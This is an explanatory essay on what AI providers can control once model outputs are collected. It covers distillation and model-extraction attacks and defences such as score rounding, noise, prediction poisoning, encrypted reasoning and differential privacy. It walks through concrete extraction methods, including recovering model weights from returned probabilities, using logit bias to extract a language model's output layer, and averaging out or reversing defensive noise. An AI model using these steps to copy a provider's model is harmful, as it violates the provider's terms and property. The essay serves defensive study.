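# What AI providers can and cannot control once model outputs have been collected

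## What a provider controls before and after an answer is sent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive an answer. Customers never receive the model itself, but they do have its answers, and anyone who gathers enough of these can train another model on them.

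In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a problem when outsiders do it without permission. Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) lists Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as small open models that gained substantial capabilities through distillation from proprietary APIs. Security researchers use a broader term, model extraction, for any attempt to reproduce a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. They call whoever does this the attacker, a term used here for anyone who collects outputs for a use the provider forbids, whatever the motive.

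### The path of one answer

When an attacker sends a maths problem through an API account, the provider sees the request, the account's history and the surrounding requests, and it can refuse to answer. If it doesn't refuse, the model generates a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text before the final answer) and then the answer. During generation, the provider can interfere with how tokens are sampled. Before its server sends the response, the provider can also filter or shorten the text, replace the trace with a summary, or remove the token probabilities.

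The response may pass through intermediaries before it reaches the attacker. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes requests that travel through cloud companies, aggregators that obscure the user's identity, and a grey market of proxies. Whatever the route, the answer ends up as a file on the attacker's disk. The attacker can then delete it, rewrite it, merge it with others or train on it, and the provider can neither see nor stop this.

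*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides model extraction into four stages: acquiring queries, interacting with the model, training the copy, and evaluating it. The provider can monitor the queries and shape the responses, but it cannot control how the attacker prepares those responses or trains on them. It can act again only if the suspected copy becomes accessible, for example through a public release, and the provider can query it.

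One exception is encrypted output, which a provider can still partly control after sending it because the customer has to return it to the provider's server to use it. Anthropic's API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program stores and sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the customer has changed the part of the conversation that precedes the block, and it ignores a block from an unlinked account. This method can't work for text the customer has to read. It also protects only the stored copy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking the encryption.

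### What the student learns from

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The attacker pairs each prompt x with the collected answer y and starts from an existing model whose weights are available. For each token of y, the training program computes the probability that the student gives to it, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It then adjusts the student's weights to lower

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

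which is the same as making the teacher's answer more probable. After many thousands of pairs the student continues new prompts in much the way the teacher would.

If the collected answer to the maths problem is just "18", the student has one number to imitate. A reasoning trace gives it hundreds of tokens that show how to break the problem down. For this reason, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues call traces an especially rich training signal in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026).

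Probabilities help for a different reason. Suppose the teacher, partway through a sentence about a patient, gives 70% to "flu", 25% to "cold" and almost nothing to "fracture". If the sampled word is "flu", the text shows only that word, while the probabilities also show that "cold" was a serious alternative and "fracture" was not. An attacker could estimate the 70% by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but would need about 84 calls to reduce the standard error to five percentage points. Some APIs return the log-probability (the logarithm of that 70%), which gives the attacker the figure in one call.

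### Counting the attacker's costs

Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, propose a way of stating how strong an attacker is. They use three quantities, written (Q, D, P).

Q is the query budget, the total number of API calls the attacker can make. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Money, rate limits and account bans limit Q, while the labour of writing good prompts aimed at the skill the attacker wants limits D. Earlier evaluations mostly treated Q and D as one number, with each prompt sent once. If Q is twice D, the attacker can send every prompt twice and keep the better answer. If Q is smaller than D, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send.

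P, the interface profile, consists of the inputs the API accepts, the processing the provider applies, and the outputs the API returns. Inputs can include sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and "prefill", the opening words of the model's answer, written by the customer. Profiles change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can reject prefill and sampling settings in code written for Haiku 4.5, and that it omits the text of the model's thinking unless the customer asks for a summary. Testing a defence under one profile therefore gives little assurance that it works under another.

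Anything the attacker does locally, including filtering, rewriting and training, has no cost in this scheme, because the provider controls access to the API but not the attacker's machines. Real collectors do seem to process outputs locally. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that the companies they accuse check the quality of what they collect in order to detect countermeasures.

"Free" is a simplification. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a million calls with 300 tokens in and 1,500 out would cost $62,400. Training a student model on the results also takes chips, electricity and engineers, as does running a second model to grade or paraphrase a million answers. A university group might run out of hardware well before it runs out of API credit. The assumption is conservative for testing a defence, because some attackers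 have fewer resources than it implies. It is the wrong assumption for working out whether distillation pays, which depends on how its cost compares with that of the attacker's next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Libon and colleagues recommend using the same comparison to set realistic budgets.

### What local computation can add

Information theory puts a ceiling on what post-processing, meaning any computation on outputs after receipt, can reveal about the teacher. Let X be something the attacker wants to know about the teacher, Y the collected answers, and Z anything the attacker computes from Y alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how far knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality is

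I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, no computation on the answers can yield more information about the teacher than the answers already carried.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) uses the example of a card drawn from a deck. The four suits are equally likely, so a player guessing the suit starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the card is red gives the player 1 bit, but they still have to choose between hearts and diamonds. No amount of processing the word "red" will give them the remaining bit.

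The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X splits in two ways:

I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y).

The bar means "given that one already knows". Because Z comes from Y alone, it adds no information about X once Y is known, and the last term is zero. I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative. So I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

The inequality limits only what an attacker can learn from the collected answers, Y, alone. Suppose a second person tells the player that the card is either a heart or a spade. That is also worth 1 bit, and together with "red" it shows that the card is a heart. Attackers can likewise combine the collected answers with textbooks, answer keys, other companies' models, and whatever the student learned before distillation began. The provider has no control over these other sources.

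Mutual information also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how much better a limited family of predictors does with the data than without it. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which is as informative as the plain text to an unlimited observer, who could decrypt it, but is noise to a language model. Decryption makes the information usable without increasing the mutual information. Similarly, the encrypted thinking blocks on an attacker's disk contain the reasoning, but no student model can learn from them.

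Cleaning up a damaged answer can recover useful content that a defence has obscured. If the defence filled a correct solution with repeated passages, deleting them adds no information about the teacher model but can leave much better training text, as Libon and colleagues found for one such defence.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this point with the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules and self-play, without human games. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, but the computation produced a great deal of learnable structure. A student model can practise in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. The inequality therefore limits what an attacker can learn about the teacher, but not how good the student can become, so it only weakly constrains a competitor who mainly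 wants the capability.

### What a defence can aim at

Providers' countermeasures pursue different ends, and each needs its own test of success.

| Aim | What the provider does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold information | Leaves out probabilities; returns a summary in place of the trace | The student misses what it could have learned from the absent part |
| Make outputs poor training material | Alters answers while trying to keep them useful to customers | The student does worse than one trained on unaltered answers |
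| Raise the cost | Sets prices, quotas and identity checks | The attacker gets fewer usable answers for the same money |
| Detect collection | Looks for suspicious prompts and accounts, then refuses or bans | Few collectors get through and few honest customers get blocked |
| Prove copying afterwards | Marks its outputs, or puts test questions to a suspect model | The test flags copies and clears unrelated models |

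Liu and colleagues are right not to merge such results into a single score, because a watermark (a statistical mark in the text) could survive training perfectly without making the student model any less capable. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. That is a large reduction in collection, but it doesn't measure how capable a student the remaining data could train.

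One measure can also both withhold output and raise the price of collecting the rest. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the API hides the raw reasoning tokens but still bills for them. In its sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the other 162, plus a summary of the reasoning on request, so each of those 162 tokens costs about seven times the listed price. Attackers and other customers both pay this higher price.

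### Who moves last

A provider can change an answer only before sending it, while an attacker can keep the file and wait for better tools. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied the same imbalance with photographs. Fawkes and LowKey are programs that make nearly invisible changes to a person's pictures before the person posts them, so that a facial recognition system trained on those pictures will later fail to recognise that person. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

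Fawkes came out in July 2020. By March 2021 a new recognition model, MagFace, had made it ineffective, and the people who had relied on it could not change pictures that companies had already scraped. Companies also did not have to wait for a new model. They could run public photographs through the same tools and train a model on the before-and-after pairs to resist the changes. The paper concludes that no arms race can develop, because a picture's protection has to work against every future model and cannot be updated.

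The comparison with model outputs is good but not perfect. Fawkes users gave their opponents a free copy of the defence, whereas a distiller typically sees only the protected answers and has no clean versions to pair them with. Old answers also lose value faster than old photographs. A face at 20 still identifies its owner at 30, but Anthropic released five new Claude models in the seven weeks to November 9, 2026, so a distiller who waits a year for a better cleaning method will be training on a superseded model's answers. A defence that holds for only a few months may therefore be worth having. Even without waiting, though, the attacker can test the student model after each attempt, change the cleaning or the training, and try again on the same files, while the provider doesn't learn which attempts failed.

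## Probability scores: rounding them, adding noise and removing them

Companies sold access to much simpler models long before chatbots. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a classifier on it, and query it through an API. A classifier sorts each input into one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, and these services returned precise probabilities along with the chosen label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that someone could use these probabilities to reconstruct the whole model.

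### Solving for the model

Their simplest target was logistic regression. This model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With d features x, weights w and constant β, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker chose x and can compute the left side, known as the log-odds, from the answer. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and β), so d + 1 answers to sufficiently different inputs are enough to find them all.

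Suppose a model has two features, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and β = −1. The attacker sends (0, 0) and receives 0.268941, whose log-odds are −1, which is β. The input (1, 0) returns 0.731059, with log-odds of 1, so the first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.377541, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. After these three queries, the attacker has an exact copy of the model and no longer has to pay to query the original.

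On the data sets Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a model trained on a million records costs no more to copy than one trained on a thousand. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, and copied one that recognises handwritten digits in 70 seconds with 650 queries.

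An obvious remedy is to return fewer decimal places. In the example above, rounding to two decimals gives the attacker 0.27, 0.73 and 0.38. The same algebra then yields β = −0.995 and weights of 1.989 and 0.505, all within about 1% of the true values. Rounding loses more information near 0 and 1, where 0.9990 and 0.9999 both become 1.00 although their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2. But the attacker can choose inputs whose scores avoid those extremes. When Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone.

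Decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, were more sensitive to rounding. The attack on them uses the score to identify the path an input took through the tree, and rounding can give two paths the same score. For most of the trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken the attack.

If the provider of a logistic regression returns only the label, an attacker learns from each query which side of a boundary the input lies on. The attacker can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. This took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as with scores. A less exact method, which needed only 827 queries, is to train a rough copy, query the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrain it. The retrained copy matched the target on more than 99% of inputs.

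Removing the scores made copying a model more expensive, but whether the new price deterred anyone depended on the size of the model. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the fiftyfold increase raised the bill to only about a dollar. Removing the scores mattered more for small neural networks. With scores, about 5,400 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target more than 99.9% of the time, while labels alone took 108,200 queries (about $54) to reach 99.2%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying the model at that price would save an attacker any money over using the API honestly.

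### Noise aimed at the student

Larger image classifiers have millions of weights, too many to recover by solving equations this way. Attackers instead sent tens of thousands of images and trained a student on the answers, the same approach that distillers of language models use now. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) measured how much accuracy such a student loses when the API returns only the top label. With 50,000 queries, it lost 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 23.4 points on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs in 200 classes. Scores seem to help the student more when there are many similar classes to tell apart.

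Orekondy and colleagues proposed altering the scores to actively mislead a student. The attacker's training program uses each answer to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the student's weights. If the rows of a matrix G hold the gradient for each class, an unaltered answer y moves the student's weights along Gᵀy, and an altered answer ỹ moves them along Gᵀỹ. The defence chooses ỹ to make the angle between these two directions as large as possible, while keeping ỹ a valid set of probabilities within a chosen distance ε of y.

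The provider doesn't know the student's weights, so it computes G from a stand-in network, which worked best when randomly initialised. For each query, the program tries putting all the probability on each class in turn, keeps the choice that misdirects the gradient most, and blends it with the original scores up to the permitted distance. This reduced the student's accuracy by 30 to 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by 13 to 28% on CUB200. The protected classifier's accuracy fell by 1 to 2%.

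Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes a defense meant to spare honest customers, whereas prediction poisoning treats every query alike. A detector measures how closely a query resembles the model's training data. Familiar inputs get the original prediction, and as inputs become less familiar, the response shifts gradually to the output of a second model built to be wrong. If most of the attacker's inputs are unfamiliar, most of the student's training data has wrong labels.

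The method relied on the fact that many attacks at the time used large numbers of unusual or synthetic images. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) objects that large models now train on broad public data and that attackers may have equally broad data, so their queries would not look unusual to the detector. The method would also give misinformation to an honest customer who submitted an unusual photograph.

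### Averaging noise away

A provider could take a cheaper route and add random noise to each score. If it draws fresh noise for every answer, the attacker can remove most of it by asking again. Suppose the true score is 0.70 and each answer carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One answer might be 0.58 and the next 0.77. The noise in the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

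0.1 / √n,

so after 100 repeats it has fallen to 0.01. The attacker has spent 100 calls from the query budget but has needed only one prompt. Differential privacy, which calibrates noise to a formal guarantee, deals with this by counting every repeat against a fixed allowance.

Noise doesn't fully average out near the ends of the scale, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. If the true score is 0.99 and the provider lowers anything above 1 to 1, the average settles at about 0.955. An attacker who knows how the provider adds noise can still work out which true score would produce that average.

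The provider's best defense against averaging is to fix the noise for each query, for instance by computing it from the input with a secret key. Identical queries then get identical answers, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. The attacker can instead make small changes to the input, such as shifting an image by one pixel or adding a space to a text. The true score barely changes, but the noise changes completely, so averaging works again. To prevent this, the provider would have to give similar inputs similar noise, and honest customers would then see similar errors across related inputs.

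Training also averages out some of the noise. A student model is trained on thousands of pictures of cats, and if the noise raises the score for "cat" on some and lowers it on others, the student tends towards the middle. Cheng and colleagues tested random alterations against an attack that sent 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the student's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 84.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fell from 58.7% to 41.7% despite 200 million queries. Random noise can therefore greatly reduce the student's accuracy when there are many classes, even if the attacker sends a very large number of queries.

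### Reversing a fixed rule

Averaging does not remove alterations that follow a rule, but an attacker who works out the rule may be able to reverse them. One simple rule is to soften the scores by taking the square root of each and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. Squaring these and rescaling again gives back the original scores exactly.

Softening can even help the attacker. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) found in *ADS-C* that a stronger form of softening, taking the fourth root of the probabilities, raised a student model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points. The softening made the small probabilities of the wrong classes large enough for the student to learn from.

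If a rule is too complicated to reverse by hand, the attacker can train a network to reverse it. Chen and colleagues published such an attack, D-DAE, in 2023, and Ullah and Khojasteh cite it as a reason to distrust any defence that applies a fixed function to the scores. An attacker can make the training data by running their own classifier, applying the suspected rule to its scores, and keeping the before-and-after pairs. Unlike the companies that faced Fawkes, though, the attacker has no copy of the defence and has to guess the rule, and a wrong guess would train the network to reverse the wrong rule.

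### Throwing the scores away

Often the attacker doesn't need to restore the original scores, because the top label is enough. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes this objection to defences that alter the scores but leave the top label unchanged. The basic form of prediction poisoning can change the label, but according to the paper, this makes the model less accurate for honest users.

Cheng and colleagues ran two attacks against the same defended classifiers. One trains a student model on the classifiers' probability scores, and the other trains it only on their labels. Both generate artificial images as queries. The table gives the accuracy of the student models, which all have the same architecture.

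| Defence | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, scores | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 84.3% | 84.0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 84.1% | 38.7% | 71.8% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

Prediction poisoning lowered the labels-only attacker's result by less than one point on either collection. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who switched from the first method to the second would have gone from 38.7% to 71.8% while sending a twentieth as many queries. Part of that gain comes from the second attack's better design, since it also outperforms the first when there is no defence, but attackers are free to choose the better design.

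MISLEADER, the defence that Cheng and colleagues propose, is the only one in the table that seriously hurts both attacks. It replaces the served model with three differently built models and returns the average of their scores. During training, each of the three plays against a simulated student, which learns to imitate it on distorted copies of the training images. The program adjusts the served model to minimise

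L(original, served) − λ L(student, served),

where L measures disagreement. The first term keeps the served model close to the original on ordinary inputs. The second rewards it for being hard to imitate on the distorted ones, and λ sets the balance.

Honest customers lose no accuracy on these tests. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because an average of several models tends to beat a single one. These more accurate models can still produce a worse student, probably because the attacks' artificial images look little like photographs, so the models can give misleading labels for them without any customer noticing. If so, the defence should be less effective against an attacker who has real photographs. Against one such attack, Cheng and colleagues report an advantage over earlier defences that exceeds 5% in many cases, which is a much smaller claim.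 None of these attackers adapted specifically to MISLEADER, and the paper leaves attackers who evolve with the defence to future work.

ADS-C, by contrast, guarantees that the top label never changes. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a method designed for text generation, to classifiers. The provider keeps a small proxy student and estimates, for each class, whether assigning that class a higher probability would make the student worse overall. It then shifts its output probabilities towards the harmful classes. When Ullah and Khojasteh applied the same strength of shift to every input, it hurt the provider more than the attacker. At one setting on CIFAR-100, the student lost 5.9 points and the served classifier lost 12.2, because the leading classes had similar probabilities on many inputs and a small shift put a wrong class first.

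ADS-C therefore sets the strength separately for each input. Suppose the top class leads a rival by 2 units of log-probability, and the alteration reduces that lead by 5 units for each unit of strength. If the top class must keep a lead of at least 0.05 units, the strength can be at most (2 − 0.05) / 5 = 0.39. Capping the strength this way leaves the served classifier's accuracy unchanged, while the student's accuracy falls from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10.

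A student trained on labels alone, however, reached 47.0% and 81.6%. An attacker who notices that the scores are hurting the student can therefore drop them and get almost the same result as an attacker on the undefended API. Even the undefended scores added little to the labels, because these classifiers are so confident. On a typical CIFAR-10 image, all the wrong classes together received less than one millionth of the probability. ADS-C therefore protected little of value in these tests, and a task where scores give the student a large advantage would be a more interesting test.

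Ullah and Khojasteh tested the labels-only attacker and reported the result prominently. Their alteration is the same each time a query repeats, so an attacker can't remove it by simple averaging, but they did not test an attacker who estimates the alteration and subtracts it. When they lifted the cap for a random tenth of inputs, the labels-only student fell to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, but only because the API was now giving wrong labels. The served classifier lost 6.4 points as well. A provider can't mislead an attacker who reads only the labels without also misleading its customers, unless attackers and customers send different kinds of input.

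### Measuring a language model's width

Language models return far longer lists of scores than image classifiers, and the scores can expose part of the model itself. At the end of its computation on a prompt, a language model has a list of h numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this list, g, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g.

The result z contains one raw score, or logit, per token, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. The model's width, h, tends to rise with its total size but is much smaller than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

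Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned that difference into an attack. Imagine a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Whatever the prompt, its five logits are a mixture of the same two columns of W, in proportions set by the hidden state. Two suitably different answers therefore determine the whole range of possible answers, and the attacker can build any third answer by mixing them. In general, if Q is a table with one column of logits per prompt, then

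rank(Q) ≤ h,

where the rank is the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others. Once the attacker has sent more than h varied prompts, the rank stops growing and equals h in practice.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so later answers are never perfect mixtures of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the answers spread out in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method found 757 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The same calculation recovers W itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

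No commercial API returned every logit. But several returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and also let customers set a "logit bias", a number added to the score of chosen tokens to encourage or ban them. An attacker could use the bias to lift any token into the top few. Subtracting two of the returned log-probabilities then cancels the unknown normalising term:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (zᵢ + bᵢ) − (zⱼ + bⱼ).

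Because the attacker set both biases, they can calculate the difference between the two logits directly. They can collect the other differences they need by keeping one token as a reference and lifting a few others at a time. The calculation needs somewhat more than h tokens, not the entire vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues extracted all of W, in this mixed form, from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost under $2,000. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were also vulnerable to the attack. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped check the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

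Unlike distillation, this attack steals only one layer, W, which can't be used on its own to answer questions or build a competing product. The attack mattered because companies had kept even the width of their models secret, and because extensions of it might recover deeper layers. OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough on its own. If an API returns only the most probable token but still accepts a logit bias between −100 and 100, the range OpenAI allowed, an attacker can raise the bias on a second token until it overtakes the first. The bias at that point equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. A binary search halves the range of possible values with each call, so 20 calls locate the gap to within 0.0002, provided it lies within the permitted range. Carlini and colleagues study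 this kind of API, among others. Providers have to consider the whole interface, because an input setting can let users recover an output that the provider has removed.

### What removal protects and what it costs

If a provider rounds a probability score or adds noise to it, the attacker's saved copy still contains some information about the original, which a later recovery method may extract. If the provider removes the score before sending the output, there is nothing to recover, and the attacker can only estimate the score from other answers, which requires more queries while the API is still open.

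The number of extra repeats depends on how common the token is. Estimating the 70% for "flu" in the earlier example took only about 84 repeats, but estimating a probability of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000. Removing log-probabilities therefore does little to hide a model's main alternatives, but an attacker needs a very large number of repeats to rebuild the long list of unlikely ones. It also leaves the text unchanged, so an attacker who only wants a student that writes like the teacher is unaffected.

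Honest customers lose the same information. A company that uses a model to sort support tickets might send every ticket with a score below 0.8 to a human employee. Without scores, it has to ask the model about each ticket several times, count the answers and pay for every call. Tramèr and colleagues considered rounding scores to two decimals because it would have almost no effect on this customer, but the attacker would lose little too.

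Altered scores may be worse than missing ones for a customer who relies on them, because a missing score makes the customer's program fail visibly, while an altered 0.8 looks like a real one. ADS-C preserves the label but changes the probabilities around it, and Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that this is a drawback for anyone who uses the full set of scores, for example to estimate risk.

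## Differential privacy: a guarantee that survives any later computation

Rounded scores, random noise and misleading scores all lost much of their effect once attackers collected more answers or changed their method. Statisticians who publish figures from confidential databases face a similar danger, but they have a defence, differential privacy, that no later computation can weaken. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figures.

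### The definition

Take two databases, x and y, that are identical except that one of them also contains Anna's record. A program M answers a question about whichever database it receives, and it uses random numbers to do so. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of databases, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs.

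Pr is the probability over M's random numbers. The factor e^ε limits how much Anna's record can change the chance of any result. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so including her record can make a result at most about 10% more likely. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a program could meet the definition while publishing a few people's complete records.

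An old survey technique shows how this works when δ is zero. Each person privately flips a coin before answering an embarrassing question. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought both true answers equally likely can become at most 75% sure of a person's true answer after hearing their response. The survey can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes". If 40% of people say "yes", that share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%.

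### Why later computation makes no difference

By the post-processing theorem, if an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is anything computed from its output. Dwork and Roth write that an analyst can't weaken the guarantee "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking about the output".

To prove this, let f be any computation on the output, and S any set of results it might produce. Let T be the set of all outputs that f turns into a result in S. Then f(M(x)) lands in S exactly when M(x) lands in T, so

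Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T]
≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ T] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[f(M(y)) ∈ S] + δ.

If f uses random numbers of its own, the inequality holds for each value they might take, and therefore also on average.

The proof doesn't depend on how long f takes to run, so the theorem covers an attacker with unlimited computing power. It also covers data that the attacker obtains years later, because f can include that data, provided it doesn't come from another release of the same private records. Netflix once published viewing histories without names, and researchers identified some subscribers by matching the histories with reviews on the Internet Movie Database. If Netflix had published only differentially private results, combining them with the reviews would have revealed almost nothing more about a subscriber in the data than about one who wasn't.

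The guarantee of differential privacy and the data processing inequality both hold for any later computation, but only differential privacy limits how much the original output can reveal. The parameters ε and δ set that limit.

### A noisy count

Suppose 120 patients in a hospital's database have a certain disease, and a researcher asks for the number. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital can therefore achieve ε-differential privacy by adding noise z from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

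(ε / 2) · e^(−ε|z|).

With ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10 in size and stays below 30 about 95% of the time. If the hospital publishes 127, the noise was 7 if the true count is 120 and 6 if it is 121. Publishing 127 is e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with a true count of 121 as with 120. No published number can separate the two cases better, because its distances from 120 and 121 never differ by more than 1. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that Anna was or wasn't the 121st patient can therefore become at most 52.5% sure either way.

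The noise doesn't grow with the database. An error of 10 matters in a count of 120 but hardly at all in a count of 120,000. Dwork and Roth calculate that with ε = 1, a statistician could publish how many Americans in the 2010 census had each of 10,000 first names, with a 95% chance that no count would be off by more than about 12.

Suppose the researcher repeats the question and gets fresh noise each time. Two answers together can be e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2 times as likely in one case as in the other. Dwork and Roth's composition theorem shows that the ε values of successive answers add up. After 100 answers the total is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee gives Anna very little protection. Simple addition overstates the loss, and a tighter version of the theorem, with δ at one in a million, gives a total of about 6.3. But privacy is still lost because the noise averages out, and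 after 10,000 answers the researcher can tell 120 from 121.

The hospital therefore has to set a total, known as a privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. If the ε values for 100 questions must add up to 0.1, an equal split gives each question 0.001 and the average error rises to 1,000, which makes a count of 120 useless. Giving the same answer whenever a question is repeated avoids some of this loss, but it doesn't help when questions only overlap, such as how many patients have the disease and how many patients not named Anna have it.

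### Too many accurate answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that a database owner who adds a moderate amount of noise to everything, without a formal budget, can fail badly to protect privacy. In their setting, each of n people has a yes-or-no secret, and the attacker can ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes".

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that if every answer about a dataset of n people is within αn of the truth, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4αn of the secrets. With 100 people and answers off by up to 5, the attacker makes at most 20 mistakes.

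The attacker only has to find a list of secrets that fits all the answers. Suppose a list fits but is wrong about more than 20 people. Then it must be wrong in the same direction about more than 10 of them, for example by giving "no" where the truth is "yes". The attacker has asked about every group, including this one, and here the list's count differs from the true count by more than 10. But both counts must be within 5 of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 10. Therefore, any list that fits is wrong about at most 20 people.

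Asking about every possible group in a database of 100 people would take 2^100 questions, so this attack is only a proof of principle. The second result is more practical. If the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of people in the database, an attacker needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and a standard optimisation method then finds the secrets quickly. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so an attacker could recover nearly every secret even from answers that are wrong by about 10, which would look vague enough to be safe.

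Cohen and colleagues report that some members of their group used such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect the data behind its statistics. In 2018, the US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Hiding who was in the training data

A trained model can also leak information about its training records. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and an attacker can use this to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from patients with one disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

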